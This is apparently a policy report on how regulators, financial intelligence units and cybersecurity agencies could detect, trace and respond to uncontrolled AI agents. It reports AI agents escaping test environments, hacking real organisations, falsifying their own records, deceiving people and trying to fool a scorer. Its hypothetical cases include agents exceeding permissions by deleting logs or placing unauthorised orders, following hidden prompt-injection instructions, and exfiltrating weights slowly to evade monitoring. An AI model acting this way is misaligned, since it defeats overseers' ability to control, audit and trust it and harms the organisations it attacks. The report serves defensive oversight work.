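FATF's horizon scan lists money laundering run by AI agents with minimal human oversight as a potential high-impact risk. These agents might look for weak points in the financial system, reroute payments in real time to avoid scrutiny, and overwhelm banks' monitoring with volume.

The scan also sets out several scenarios. In one, a professional launderer builds agents that shop online, gamble and move small sums between accounts when the risk of detection is lowest. In another, agents recruit and manage the holders of hundreds of mule accounts, use deepfakes to pass identity checks, and launder millions of dollars a month through the accounts. In a third, an agent advises a sanctions evader on which countries have the weakest controls. FATF says that several of its scenarios draw on real cases but does not identify which ones or which details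 are real. The scenarios are therefore useful for planning but do not establish that agents have done any of this.

FATF also mentions "autonomous wallets", in a sentence about tools that can split up assets and move them through several countries in near real time. It doesn't define the term or give an example. It might mean a wallet whose key an agent holds, or a program that forwards coins according to fixed rules. The difference matters to an investigator because only the program with fixed rules is sure to behave the same way next time.

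In each of these scenarios, a criminal designs or uses the agent. FATF's July 2026 update likewise warns that criminals may use agents to find flaws in financial software, and may run open-weight models on their own hardware to avoid the safeguards of commercial products.

AUSTRAC's May 2026 update similarly treats AI as broadening existing risks, not as a separate channel for laundering. AUSTRAC's head, Brendan Thomas, said that in some cases technology was automating laundering that people used to do by hand. According to Chmiel, AUSTRAC's companion update on weapons financing describes sanctioned states using AI to automate networks of shell companies, invent businesses, forge trade documents and plan how to evade sanctions.

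FinCEN's *Advisories/Bulletins/Fact Sheets* page includes notices on sextortion and cryptocurrency kiosks, and FATF cites a FinCEN alert on deepfake fraud and a similar one from Luxembourg's FIU. None of these publications describes a typology (a recognised pattern of suspicious activity) for an AI agent with no human behind it, or mentions a reporting form with a category for one.

Financial intelligence units (FIUs) build typologies largely from the reports they receive. In September 2026, for example, FinCEN published an analysis of nearly $13 billion linked to suspected scams run from overseas, with an alert asking firms to watch for more. This method doesn't work for activity that nobody reports. Without a published typology, an employee who notices a strange automated account will report it as fraud or as a money mule account, or won't report it at all, and the FIU will have no cases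 involving AI agents from which to build a typology.

FIUs could break this circle without redesigning their reporting forms. In 2026, the U.S. Treasury issued an advisory on fraud linked to unlawful employment. It gave banks 18 warning signs and asked them to write a set code in an existing field of their reports, which analysts could then search for. An FIU could introduce a similar code for suspected uncontrolled agents. Most of the reports carrying it would be wrong, for the reasons in the calculation above, but investigators could search them when a real case emerged.

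### What governments measure outside regulated firms

The Financial Action Task Force's (FATF) standards apply to cryptocurrency mainly through virtual asset service providers (VASPs). Nobody has a duty to report a payment that goes directly from an AI agent's unhosted wallet to a seller's. FATF calls this a structural gap. Stablecoin issuers can partly fill it by filing their own reports.

Decentralised finance (DeFi) creates a similar gap. It is blockchain software that lets people trade or lend without a bank or exchange. Some services are called decentralised but have someone in control, and FATF's rules apply to those services. Identifying who controls them has proved difficult almost everywhere.

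FATF's July 2026 update gives a rough idea of how much governments know about these areas. It is based on a survey that 147 of 205 jurisdictions replied to, though not all of them answered every question.

| Measure | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Have passed the Travel Rule | 91 of 109 |
| Have passed the Travel Rule and acted to supervise or enforce it | 36 of 91 |
| Have licensed or registered a VASP | 76 of 130 |
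| Collect and assess data on direct transfers between users | 31 of 133 |
| Have assessed the risks of DeFi | 26 of 142 |
| Have licensed or registered a DeFi service | 2 of 142 |

Few jurisdictions collect data on direct transfers, even though 58 of the 66 that rated the risk rated it high. The data is hard to collect, and when FATF tried to estimate the size of this market, it did not publish definitive figures because the data from different companies varied so widely.

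The situation may be worse than the table suggests, because governments reported these answers themselves and FATF did not check them. FATF's assessors found that only 48 of the 149 jurisdictions they examined met or mostly met its standard for assessing and managing cryptocurrency risks, although 124 of the 145 jurisdictions that answered the survey's question about risk assessments said they had carried one out. FATF also assumes that the 58 jurisdictions that did not reply have made no progress. On that assumption, the share collecting data on direct transfers falls from 23 per cent to about 15.

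These figures describe the capacity to monitor cryptocurrency in general, and a country could do well on every measure and still be unable to recognise an agent. But a government that does not know how much money moves directly between wallets has no baseline for noticing an increase in agents' payments. AUSTRAC acknowledges that the duties on VASPs are concentrated at the points where people exchange ordinary money for cryptocurrency or back, which leaves gaps in what the authorities can see of payments that stay in cryptocurrency throughout.

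### What tracing recovered after the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. US authorities blame North Korea, which denies involvement. The theft is a useful test of tracing because conditions were nearly ideal. Binance was rich and knew of the theft at once, the sum was enormous, and several tracing companies and the FBI joined the search. But the thieves moved most of the money out of Binance in about 20 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*.

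Within an hour, the stablecoin issuers Circle and Tether had frozen $2.4 billion, according to Ari Redbord of TRM Labs in CBS News' *How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole*. The frozen total later reached $2.85 billion. That was 44 per cent of what the tracing company Elliptic thinks the hackers took, compared with about 3 per cent after the 2025 theft from another exchange, Bybit, according to Voice of America's *КНДР конвертувала у біткоїни понад $200 млн викраденої з біржі Binance криптовалюти*.

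Much of the improvement came from what the hackers happened to steal. Stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze, made up 54 per cent of the stolen funds, or about $3.5 billion. The hackers swapped $786 million of these into other currencies before the freeze. Another $2.4 billion or so was in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them. The security council of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, did freeze a small part of this, 8,426 ether held on that network.

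In November the US Justice Department obtained court authority to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen funds. CBS News' *FBI says it's recovered $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* calls this a recovery, but a judge normally still has to decide who has a legitimate claim to the money before it can be returned. Binance got its first funds back in early December, according to Jeong's *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*. After five weeks, it had received $27.8 million, about 0.4 per cent of what it lost.

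Investigators have traced much of the rest but have not been able to seize it. A court in Abu Dhabi issued a worldwide freezing order, but according to UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack*, the order cannot stop transfers from wallets that the thieves control. By late November the money had passed through more than 27,000 wallets on 16 blockchains in about 90,000 transactions, according to Infobae's *Hackers norcoreanos usan plataformas cripto poco conocidas* (2026).

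More than $600 million of the stolen money went through THORChain, a decentralised exchange that does not check customers' identities, although some coins may have passed through twice. Two days after the theft, the FBI had asked the people running THORChain's computers to block the thieves' addresses. One of THORChain's founders replied to the coverage, "It's not laundering if you can track where it went" (Howcroft, *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul*). Tracking the money did not recover any of it, and it was becoming harder to track. Elliptic had seen about $10 million enter coinjoins by 9 November and $342 million by 26 November.

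Elliptic expects the best chance to intervene will come when the thieves try to turn their bitcoin into ordinary money, because they will need an exchange or a broker that can be traced and blocked. It thinks they have cashed out very little so far. An AI agent might never cash out, because it could spend stolen bitcoin directly on servers and access to models.

Issuers also acted within an hour because the largest theft in the history of cryptocurrency was under way, but they would have no reason to act on an agent's monthly server bill, even if they could see it. An agent that kept its savings in stablecoins would still be vulnerable once someone had identified its wallet, so a government that learned of such a wallet in time should probably contact the issuer first.

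The theft also shows how little investigators can learn from a ledger about who is making the decisions. The launderers created a new wallet about every 30 seconds and made a transaction about every 10, which led some observers to suspect AI agents. Elliptic replied that the laundering was clearly automated but that "nothing we have seen shows an AI agent making decisions", according to The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026). Standard automation software is the most likely explanation, but an AI agent could write and run the same kind of software, and the transactions would look identical.

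### Privacy, cost and wrongly blocked customers

Governments could try to close these gaps by extending reporting duties to the makers of wallets and DeFi software, requiring banks to share more data, or giving FIUs direct access to payments. The main objection is that such measures would affect many innocent people for every agent they found. If a bank automatically blocked every account that the detector in the example flagged, it would lock out about 1,000 customers to stop one agent. Many of them would be small businesses flagged only because they had automated their bills.

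Existing controls already cause some of this harm. One supervisor at the Eurofi seminar called for fewer blunt controls and more targeted ones. He said that when banks cut off customers based on fragmentary information, those customers lose confidence in the system, while the criminals who sometimes exploit them remain active. He also argued that a bank that uses AI to block people must be able to explain why it blocked them. An alert that an account behaves like software would be a poor explanation on its own.

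The controls are also expensive. A review of the ten largest banks in one country put the direct costs at hundreds of millions of euros, and Revolut assigns more than a third of its 13,000 employees to this work. This spending covers every kind of financial crime, so comparing it with the risk from agents alone would be unfair. The relevant figures are the cost of extra monitoring for agents and the number of agents it would find, but nobody seems to have estimated either.

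Privacy is a stronger objection to monitoring cryptocurrency than to monitoring bank accounts, because a public ledger is permanent and visible to everyone, while a bank statement is visible to the bank. Once someone links a name to an address, anybody who learns of the link can read that person's past payments. THORChain's co-founder Chad Barraford says that 98 per cent of its trading is for people's own financial freedom, and that criminals would go elsewhere if it closed. He has an obvious interest in that figure, but he is probably right that some criminals would move, and an AI agent could move faster than most people.

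Sharing information about a specific suspicion seems easier to defend. In June 2026 FinCEN encouraged US financial institutions to make more use of a law that lets them exchange information, including video surveillance, about suspected financial crime, according to Willkie's *FinCEN issues guidance urging financial institutions to combat fraud through information sharing* (2026). A bank that had received a forged passport from a device could ask others whether they had seen the same device. An industry representative told the Eurofi seminar that European firms are more hesitant, partly because they are unsure what data protection law allows.

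This kind of sharing intrudes on fewer people, and it narrows the search in the way that made the detector useful in the example. But it only works if somebody already has a suspicion. With an uncontrolled agent, that person is more likely to be the owner of a computer the agent has broken into than an employee at its bank.

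## What cybersecurity agencies can see

The owner of a hacked computer is more likely to call a cybersecurity agency or the police than a financial intelligence unit. The evidence is mainly records of connections, sign-ins and the programs that ran. Agencies such as the UK's NCSC and the US's CISA collect some of it, but companies hold most of it, and neither agency can simply demand it.

### Which records would show an agent at work

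An agent that is gaining money or computing power leaves traces with several different companies.

| What the agent does | What the record shows | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies itself or takes data | Connections between machines, with times and volumes | Network owners, internet providers |
| Mines cryptocurrency | Processors running at full load, connections to mining services | The machine's owner or a cloud company |
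| Uses stolen login details | Sign-ins from unfamiliar places or devices | The company that runs the service |
| Rents a server | Customer details, payments, type of machine, hours of use | The cloud company |
| Uses a closed model | The account, its prompts and the model's replies | The model's developer |

Unusual outgoing traffic is the most familiar warning sign. Copying a 100-gigabyte model in ten minutes takes about 1.3 gigabits per second, which would stand out on many company networks. Copying it over a day takes only about 9 megabits per second, roughly as much as two high-definition video streams. If the model is open-weight, a new server could also download it from a public website, and nothing large would have to leave the hacked network.

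Cryptocurrency mining is easier to recognise than a running language model, because miners usually connect to known services that divide the work among many machines. A firewall detected ROME's mining partly from its traffic. Running a language model also keeps processors busy for long periods, but legitimate AI companies use rented processors in the same way.

The use of stolen login details is harder to detect. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that detection tools typically learn what normal behaviour looks like, so an intruder using a trusted agent's identity may go unnoticed until other evidence reveals the intrusion.

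Cloud companies know a lot about their customers but much less about what the customers' programs are doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) sorts this information by how easily a company could use it. Companies already collect some of it for billing and some to keep their services running. They could collect more with existing tools, and some companies do. They typically cannot keep or inspect the rest, by design. A cloud company may therefore see that a server has been busy for a month without being able to tell whether an agent is running on it.

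The developer of a closed model has the fullest record, since every prompt and reply passes through its computers. For an open-weight model on a rented server, the only comparable record is on that server.

### How an agency obtains the records

Cybersecurity agencies mostly rely on others to volunteer logs and records. A victim can hand over its own logs, and security companies often pass on what they find. A US cloud company has less freedom, because the Stored Communications Act generally bars it from giving customers' records to the government without a legal order, with exceptions such as when someone's life is in danger. The company can share account records more freely with another company than with the FBI.

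Some organisations must report serious incidents. The UK's 2018 network security regulations gave cloud companies and operators of essential services 72 hours to notify their regulator, and a 2022 US law directs CISA to set the same deadline for critical infrastructure. These duties apply only when there is an incident, and an agent that rents a server and pays its bill does not cause one. Even a harmful agent may fall outside the rules if it had permission to be on the system. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

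Neither agency is a police force, and both depend largely on the police for evidence to use in court. CISA can issue subpoenas, but only to identify the owners of vulnerable devices in critical infrastructure. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which can seek warrants to intercept communications or hack into computers. A minister and a judicial commissioner must both approve each warrant.

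They also have their own sensors. CISA monitors traffic on civilian federal networks, and the NCSC runs a service that checks the internet addresses public bodies try to reach. These sensors would detect an agent on a commercial server only if it had contact with a government network, so an absence of alerts is weak evidence about how many such agents exist.

### What the six-agency guidance would change

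On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance from six agencies in five countries. The guidance is for organisations that build, sell or run agents. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks and never granting them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems.

Several of the recommendations would also produce better evidence. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, with keys that no other agent shares. The operator should keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key that is not on it. Agents should not be able to write to the logs of their own actions, and a person should review any request to delete logs. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to also "clean up the firewall logs",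 and the agent deletes them because it has the necessary permissions.

None of this guidance binds an agent that has no cooperative operator, and such an agent would not register itself or preserve its logs for investigators. The guidance could still help protect companies. A company that refuses unregistered agents is harder for an uncontrolled one to exploit, and login details that expire after each job are less useful if stolen. The guidance could also help investigators, because an uncontrolled agent may well have started out under someone's control. If its former operator followed the guidance, investigators would at least know which model the agent used, what it could reach and when it stopped behaving as expected.

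The agencies acknowledge that these records are difficult to use. Logs of long reasoning are huge and repetitive, and tools may act outside the part of the system that the operator monitors. When several agents share a task, it can be hard to tell which one caused an error. The agencies also note that industry reports focus on people misusing AI platforms, so investigators have few published examples of threats specific to agents.

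### Verifiable identities for agents

NIST is working on the identity part of the problem. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. One of these standards, OAuth, lets a service issue a token, which is a piece of data that permits certain actions for a limited time. If the token identifies both the agent and the person who authorised it, the service can log both.

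Many agents currently use a person's login. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) lists "loss of non-repudiation" among the resulting risks, meaning nobody can prove afterwards who performed an action. Booth and colleagues asked for advice on tying agents' actions to human approval and making logs tamper-proof.

Their project would do little about uncontrolled agents, at least at first. It concentrates on agents inside businesses, where the operator has more control, and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. Booth and colleagues say later work could cover public-facing agents and those that individuals run.

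The NIST project is also at an early stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project's status as "soliciting comments", and a summary of the responses has now been published. Companies disagree about the design. Wallsten and Lam summarise filings on agent security in which GoDaddy favours a naming system based on internet domains and Okta wants agents to have "first-class digital identities" of their own. They warn that whichever design NIST adopts could give its backers a lasting advantage, even if the standard is voluntary.

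A verified identity can show that a registered agent made a request, but the lack of one shows very little, since people and ordinary programs would not have one either. Widespread registration could still shorten a search. If a cloud company had 10,000 accounts run by software and 95 per cent of them carried verified identities, investigators would have 500 left to check. They would miss an agent that had stolen a registered agent's keys, or one that was passing as a person.

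### Proposals to make cloud companies check their customers

Since at least 2023, researchers have proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes checks on customers who rent more than a set amount of computing power, and on those customers' ultimate owners. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds a duty to report suspicious activity and to refuse unverified customers above the threshold. Both plans target large AI projects. An agent trying only to keep itself running needs far less computing power, so it would probably stay below any threshold designed for such projects.

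In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that came closer to what an investigator of agents would want. It would require US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to collect identity information on foreign customers, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* describes. The identity checks would apply regardless of how much computing a customer used. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the proposal as not enacted in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked one of the executive orders behind it, and there is no sign that the department has completed the rule since.

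US policy has since concentrated on keeping computing power from China. A rule on chip exports to China and Macau, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, requires recipients to use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. The same month, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). The act would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled chips directly. In November, NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported that the Senate had not yet passed it.

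The department then acted under its existing powers. Since 2009 it had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows that exemption. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

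According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. An H100 processor scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Renting that many at $2.50 to $4 an hour each would cost $1.4 million to $2.2 million a month. An agent running a terabyte-sized model on 16 H100s would use about 2 per cent of the threshold capacity.

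The rule requires suppliers to find out whether a foreign data centre has customers from the restricted countries, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If doubt remains, the government presumes that the supplier knew a licence was necessary. But a data centre could answer truthfully about every customer's nationality without knowing that one of them was an AI agent. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

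None of these measures requires a cloud company to identify an ordinary customer who rents one processor. A law that did so would affect a great many people and businesses, and an agent could still use a borrowed identity or break into an existing account. A better rule would probably require a check only after a specific event, such as a credible complaint about a server or a payment from an unhosted wallet. This would miss an agent that pays by card and attracts no complaints, but it would limit checks to cases where there is some reason for suspicion.

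### One server followed across agencies

Suppose a hospital in Ohio finds an intruder in its network and traces the connection to a server at a US cloud company. The company confirms that the server is attacking other networks too. An unsupervised AI agent is running on the server, but nobody knows this yet. The table shows the steps of the investigation under US law, with rough estimates of the delays.

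| Link | Legal power needed | Likely delay | Where the trail can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server to police | None for the hospital's own report | Hours to days | The company closes the account and wipes the server |
| Bill to wallet | Subpoena to the cloud company, perhaps another to its payment processor | Days to weeks | The customer used a stolen card or prepaid credit |
| Wallet to exchange | None, because the ledger is public | Hours to days | The coins came through a mixer, or from customers who paid the agent directly |
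| Exchange to identity | Subpoena in the US, or a formal request to another country | Weeks in the US, months abroad | The identity document was false |
| Identity to operator | Interview, or a warrant to search the person's devices | Days to weeks | The person sold the account, was hacked, or lost control of the agent |

The most valuable evidence can be lost on the first day. A cloud company that finds an attacking server will want to shut it down, but that can erase the agent's working memory, its notes and the secret key to its wallet. The police can ask the company to preserve its records for 90 days while they get a legal order, but if the company has already wiped the server, only the billing records will be left to save. The company should therefore cut the server off from the internet and copy its disk and memory before turning it off. Investigators would then need a warrant to read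 the copy.

A subpoena for a cloud company's billing records can cover the customer's name, the IP addresses the customer connected from and how the customer paid. If the customer paid in cryptocurrency through a processor, the cloud company may have only a reference number, and investigators will have to ask the processor for the wallet address.

If the exchange is American and everyone answers promptly, the police might have a name in about three weeks. If the exchange is abroad, it could take much longer. A 2013 review for the White House found that foreign governments' formal requests to the US for evidence took about ten months on average. FinCEN could instead ask its counterpart in the exchange's country through the Egmont Group, a network of FIUs. This is often quicker, but investigators usually receive the answer as intelligence and need further permission to use it in court.

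British police investigating the same server could order the records directly from the US cloud company, at least for a serious crime, under a UK–US agreement in force since 2022. The agreement covers companies that carry or store people's data, so it probably would not help them get records from the exchange.

The police can do all of this because the attack on the hospital gives them a crime to investigate. If the cloud company had noticed only that a customer's server was unusually busy, and had never spoken to a person there, the police would have had no obvious grounds for the first subpoena. The company could still close the account under its own terms, but the agent could open another elsewhere.

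Even three weeks is slow when an agent can copy itself in under an hour. To stop the agent, investigators should look for its other servers while they wait for a name. The cloud company can search its own accounts for the same wallet, login key or unusual software, perhaps within minutes, and send those details to its competitors. This search would miss copies that had changed all three, but it does not depend on identifying a person.

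### Where cyber and financial investigators share data

Some of the channels for such a case already exist. Since 2016, FinCEN has asked US banks to include technical details, such as internet addresses and device identifiers, when they report suspicious activity involving computers. An analyst could match the hospital's intruder to a bank customer if the agent had used the same internet address for the intrusion and the banking. In the UK, the National Crime Agency contains both the national cybercrime unit and the FIU, which should at least make it easier for them to communicate.

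The clearest measured results come from fraud cases. When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer to the FBI's internet crime centre, its staff contact the banks to try to stop the money. In 2023 they did this in 3,008 cases and got holds on $538 million of the $758 million at stake, or 71 per cent. This success, like the freezes that FinCEN reported, depends largely on victims noticing the fraud quickly.

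Industries also exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres. Wallsten and Lam report a proposal to use these centres to share information about agents across sectors. Splunk, Partnership on AI and others told NIST that standards for logging what agents do are still underdeveloped, so two companies that saw the same agent might describe it differently.

AI institutes are part of the cyber channels but apparently not the financial ones. AISI works with the NCSC and briefed it on the July incident. In the US, the founding members of the TRAINS Taskforce included CISA and the National Security Agency but not the Treasury, which includes FinCEN. Neither AISI nor its US counterpart is known to take part routinely in exchanges of suspicious transaction reports, which are highly confidential by law.

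The institutes could help without reading those reports. They have watched agents rent servers, move model files and open wallets in controlled tests, and they could publish the network and payment records. Banks and cloud companies, which have no confirmed cases of their own, could then compare suspicious accounts with those records.

### Whether software or a person made the decision

Suppose the investigators get everything they asked for and can show that a certain account rented the server at 3:12 a.m. and that a program on it attacked the hospital four minutes later. The speed suggests automation, but an ordinary script could have done the same, as with the Binance laundering. A person could also have been directing an agent step by step from another computer.

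The agent's own record would be the best evidence, because it should contain the instructions the agent received and its reasoning. The developer of a closed model may have a copy that the agent could not alter, but an agent running an open-weight model on the rented server may have been able to rewrite or delete the only copy. OpenAI's agents falsified small parts of their records during the Hugging Face attack, so investigators could not safely assume that a surviving record was accurate.

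Running the agent again would not show whether it chose to attack the first time either. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that the same prompt can lead to different actions, because models' output is partly random and their surroundings change. If the agent attacked a hospital in 3 of 100 reruns, that would show it could have chosen the original attack, but not that it did.

A complete and accurate record could still leave the question open. It might show that a person told the agent in June to earn money and that the agent attacked the hospital in September, after thousands of steps without further instruction. That would be strong evidence that software chose the target, but the person might still have expected such an attack or sent other instructions through a channel that left no trace on the server. Investigators would have to look for evidence of this on the person's own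 devices, which they can do only if they have identified the right person.

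## Incident reporting, exercises and plans for response

Responders often have to stop an agent before they know why it acted. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes. On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices for handling such events, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks.

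### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set on the task, or the measures that keep people in charge. The limits can be implicit, so the operator need not have forbidden the action. In AISI's July test, for example, nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

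Suppose a firm has an agent that compares office supply prices but has no permission to buy anything. To check a delivery date, the agent places an $8,000 order with a saved card it has found. Nobody told it to, so this is a control incident, and the agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples. If the order had been for $8, the firm could argue that the action was not significant. The agencies have left severity scores for future work, so firms have to decide for themselves what counts as significant.

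Now suppose the agent makes the same payment because a supplier's web page contains a hidden instruction to place the order. An attacker directed this payment, so it counts as a cybersecurity incident rather than an uninstructed payment, although the firm loses the same $8,000.

In a third version, the agent tries to pay on its own initiative and the firm's payment system blocks the payment, which is most naturally classed as a near miss. But if the agent had got round a password control to reach the card details, that step might already be a control incident, even though the payment failed. If a hidden instruction had led the agent to attempt the payment, the event would be neither a near miss nor a control incident.

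The definition therefore depends on the cause of an action, which may be the last thing investigators learn. An operator that waited for certainty before using the term "control incident" could wait weeks. Reporting a suspected incident and correcting the report later would be more sensible.

### From preparation to reporting

The ten practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Much of the preparation is ordinary security. An agent should have only the access its task requires and should connect only to approved addresses. In the example, the limit on access would have kept the agent from reaching the saved card. Operators should take particular care with any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. They should also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often.

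To detect trouble, operators should monitor the model's reasoning and outputs, the software around it, the machine and the network. They can also plant canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its bounds. The agencies warn operators to treat the agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because people cannot read that much data. Under the practices, operators should test their monitors with people as well as AI systems.

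Once an alarm sounds, automatic controls should shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. The operator should revoke any login details the agent has reached and save the evidence, including the weights, the logs and the actions that the software blocked. According to National Law Review, the practices also call for people to verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family. This seems wise because agents falsified records during the Hugging Face attack.

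Before restarting the system, the operator should rebuild it from verified copies and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. Incidents during training need extra care because a clumsy repair could reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to hide it.

At the reporting stage, the agencies ask operators to notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including the owners of systems it only passed through on the way to its target. Operators should also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders. They should meet any legal duty to report to CISA or the police, and then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA's AI security centre about control incidents and near misses. These voluntary reports should explain the unsanctioned action, because an account of the damaged system alone would not show why the agent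 acted. Where publication is appropriate, the agencies want it as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

### What NIST's workshop found

The practices were one result of a wider effort. The White House's 2025 AI plan told NIST to bring AI into the standards and methods of incident response teams, including "fly-away kits", the portable equipment responders take to a site. On 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society.

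Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, opened the discussion by asking whether AI incidents differ from those that existing guidance covers. The participants found several differences, according to ExecutiveGov. Ordinary monitoring of networks and logins may miss a change in a model's behaviour. Isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to many connected services, so responders may need to cancel its permissions everywhere at once. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce what happened.

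Participants also found that those who need the evidence often don't have it. A business might buy an agent from a reseller, which rents the model from a developer, which runs it on a cloud company's machines. Each company may hold part of the record without having promised to share it. The workshop therefore recommended contracts that give customers audit rights, prompt notice of incidents and a commitment to preserve evidence. These terms would cost little to add, and a government could start with its own contracts. They would not help a victim who has no contract with any of the companies involved.

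Another difficulty, according to MeriTalk, is that the prompts and outputs investigators need may contain customers' private information. Besides its new guidance on incidents, NIST plans to hold exercises and may revise its advice on logs, but it has set no deadlines.

### Whether voluntary practices help victims

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims exposed. The objection is partly fair. The agencies do ask operators to warn victims and to set up a channel for outsiders to report an agent. But a hospital that finds an unknown agent in its network must first work out whose it is, and the practices offer little help with that. Companies that ignore the advice also face no direct penalty.

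The practices may still have some legal effect. National Law Review expects courts to use them as a benchmark for what a reasonable developer would do, and the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance forms. A company that had no shutdown plan would then find it harder to defend itself after an accident. This would help victims who can afford to sue, but not until some time after the harm.

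CyberScoop also reports complaints that Anthropic and OpenAI rely on a few small non-profits, such as METR and Redwood Research, to investigate incidents when they could hire established incident response firms. An established firm probably knows more about preserving evidence, while METR has more experience of reading an agent's reasoning, and a serious investigation would need both skills.

Another gap is international. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues for a shared record of incidents and near misses that would describe the agent's assignment, the limit it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. This would let a British evaluator learn from a failure in California without waiting for press reports. Companies would have to trust that competitors and hostile governments could not exploit the details, so the shared version would probably leave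 out the most useful technical parts.

### Laws that require a report

A few laws already oblige companies to report, but they differ a good deal on what they cover.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty for failing to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
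| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | A safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours | State government | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
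| US critical infrastructure law (CIRCIA), final rule still pending | A substantial cyber incident at a covered organisation | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA | A subpoena, then court action |

California's law has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A California State Assembly document lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is tampering with or stealing a model's weights, and the second is losing control of a model, but both count only if somebody dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more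 than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. The agents' attempts to fool a scorer come closest to meeting the deception trigger, but a developer could easily argue that these attempts did not raise the risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener thinks settling for the narrower law was a mistake.

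OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such a rule would fit the July attack well but not some other control incidents, such as an agent spending its operator's money or mining cryptocurrency on its operator's machines.

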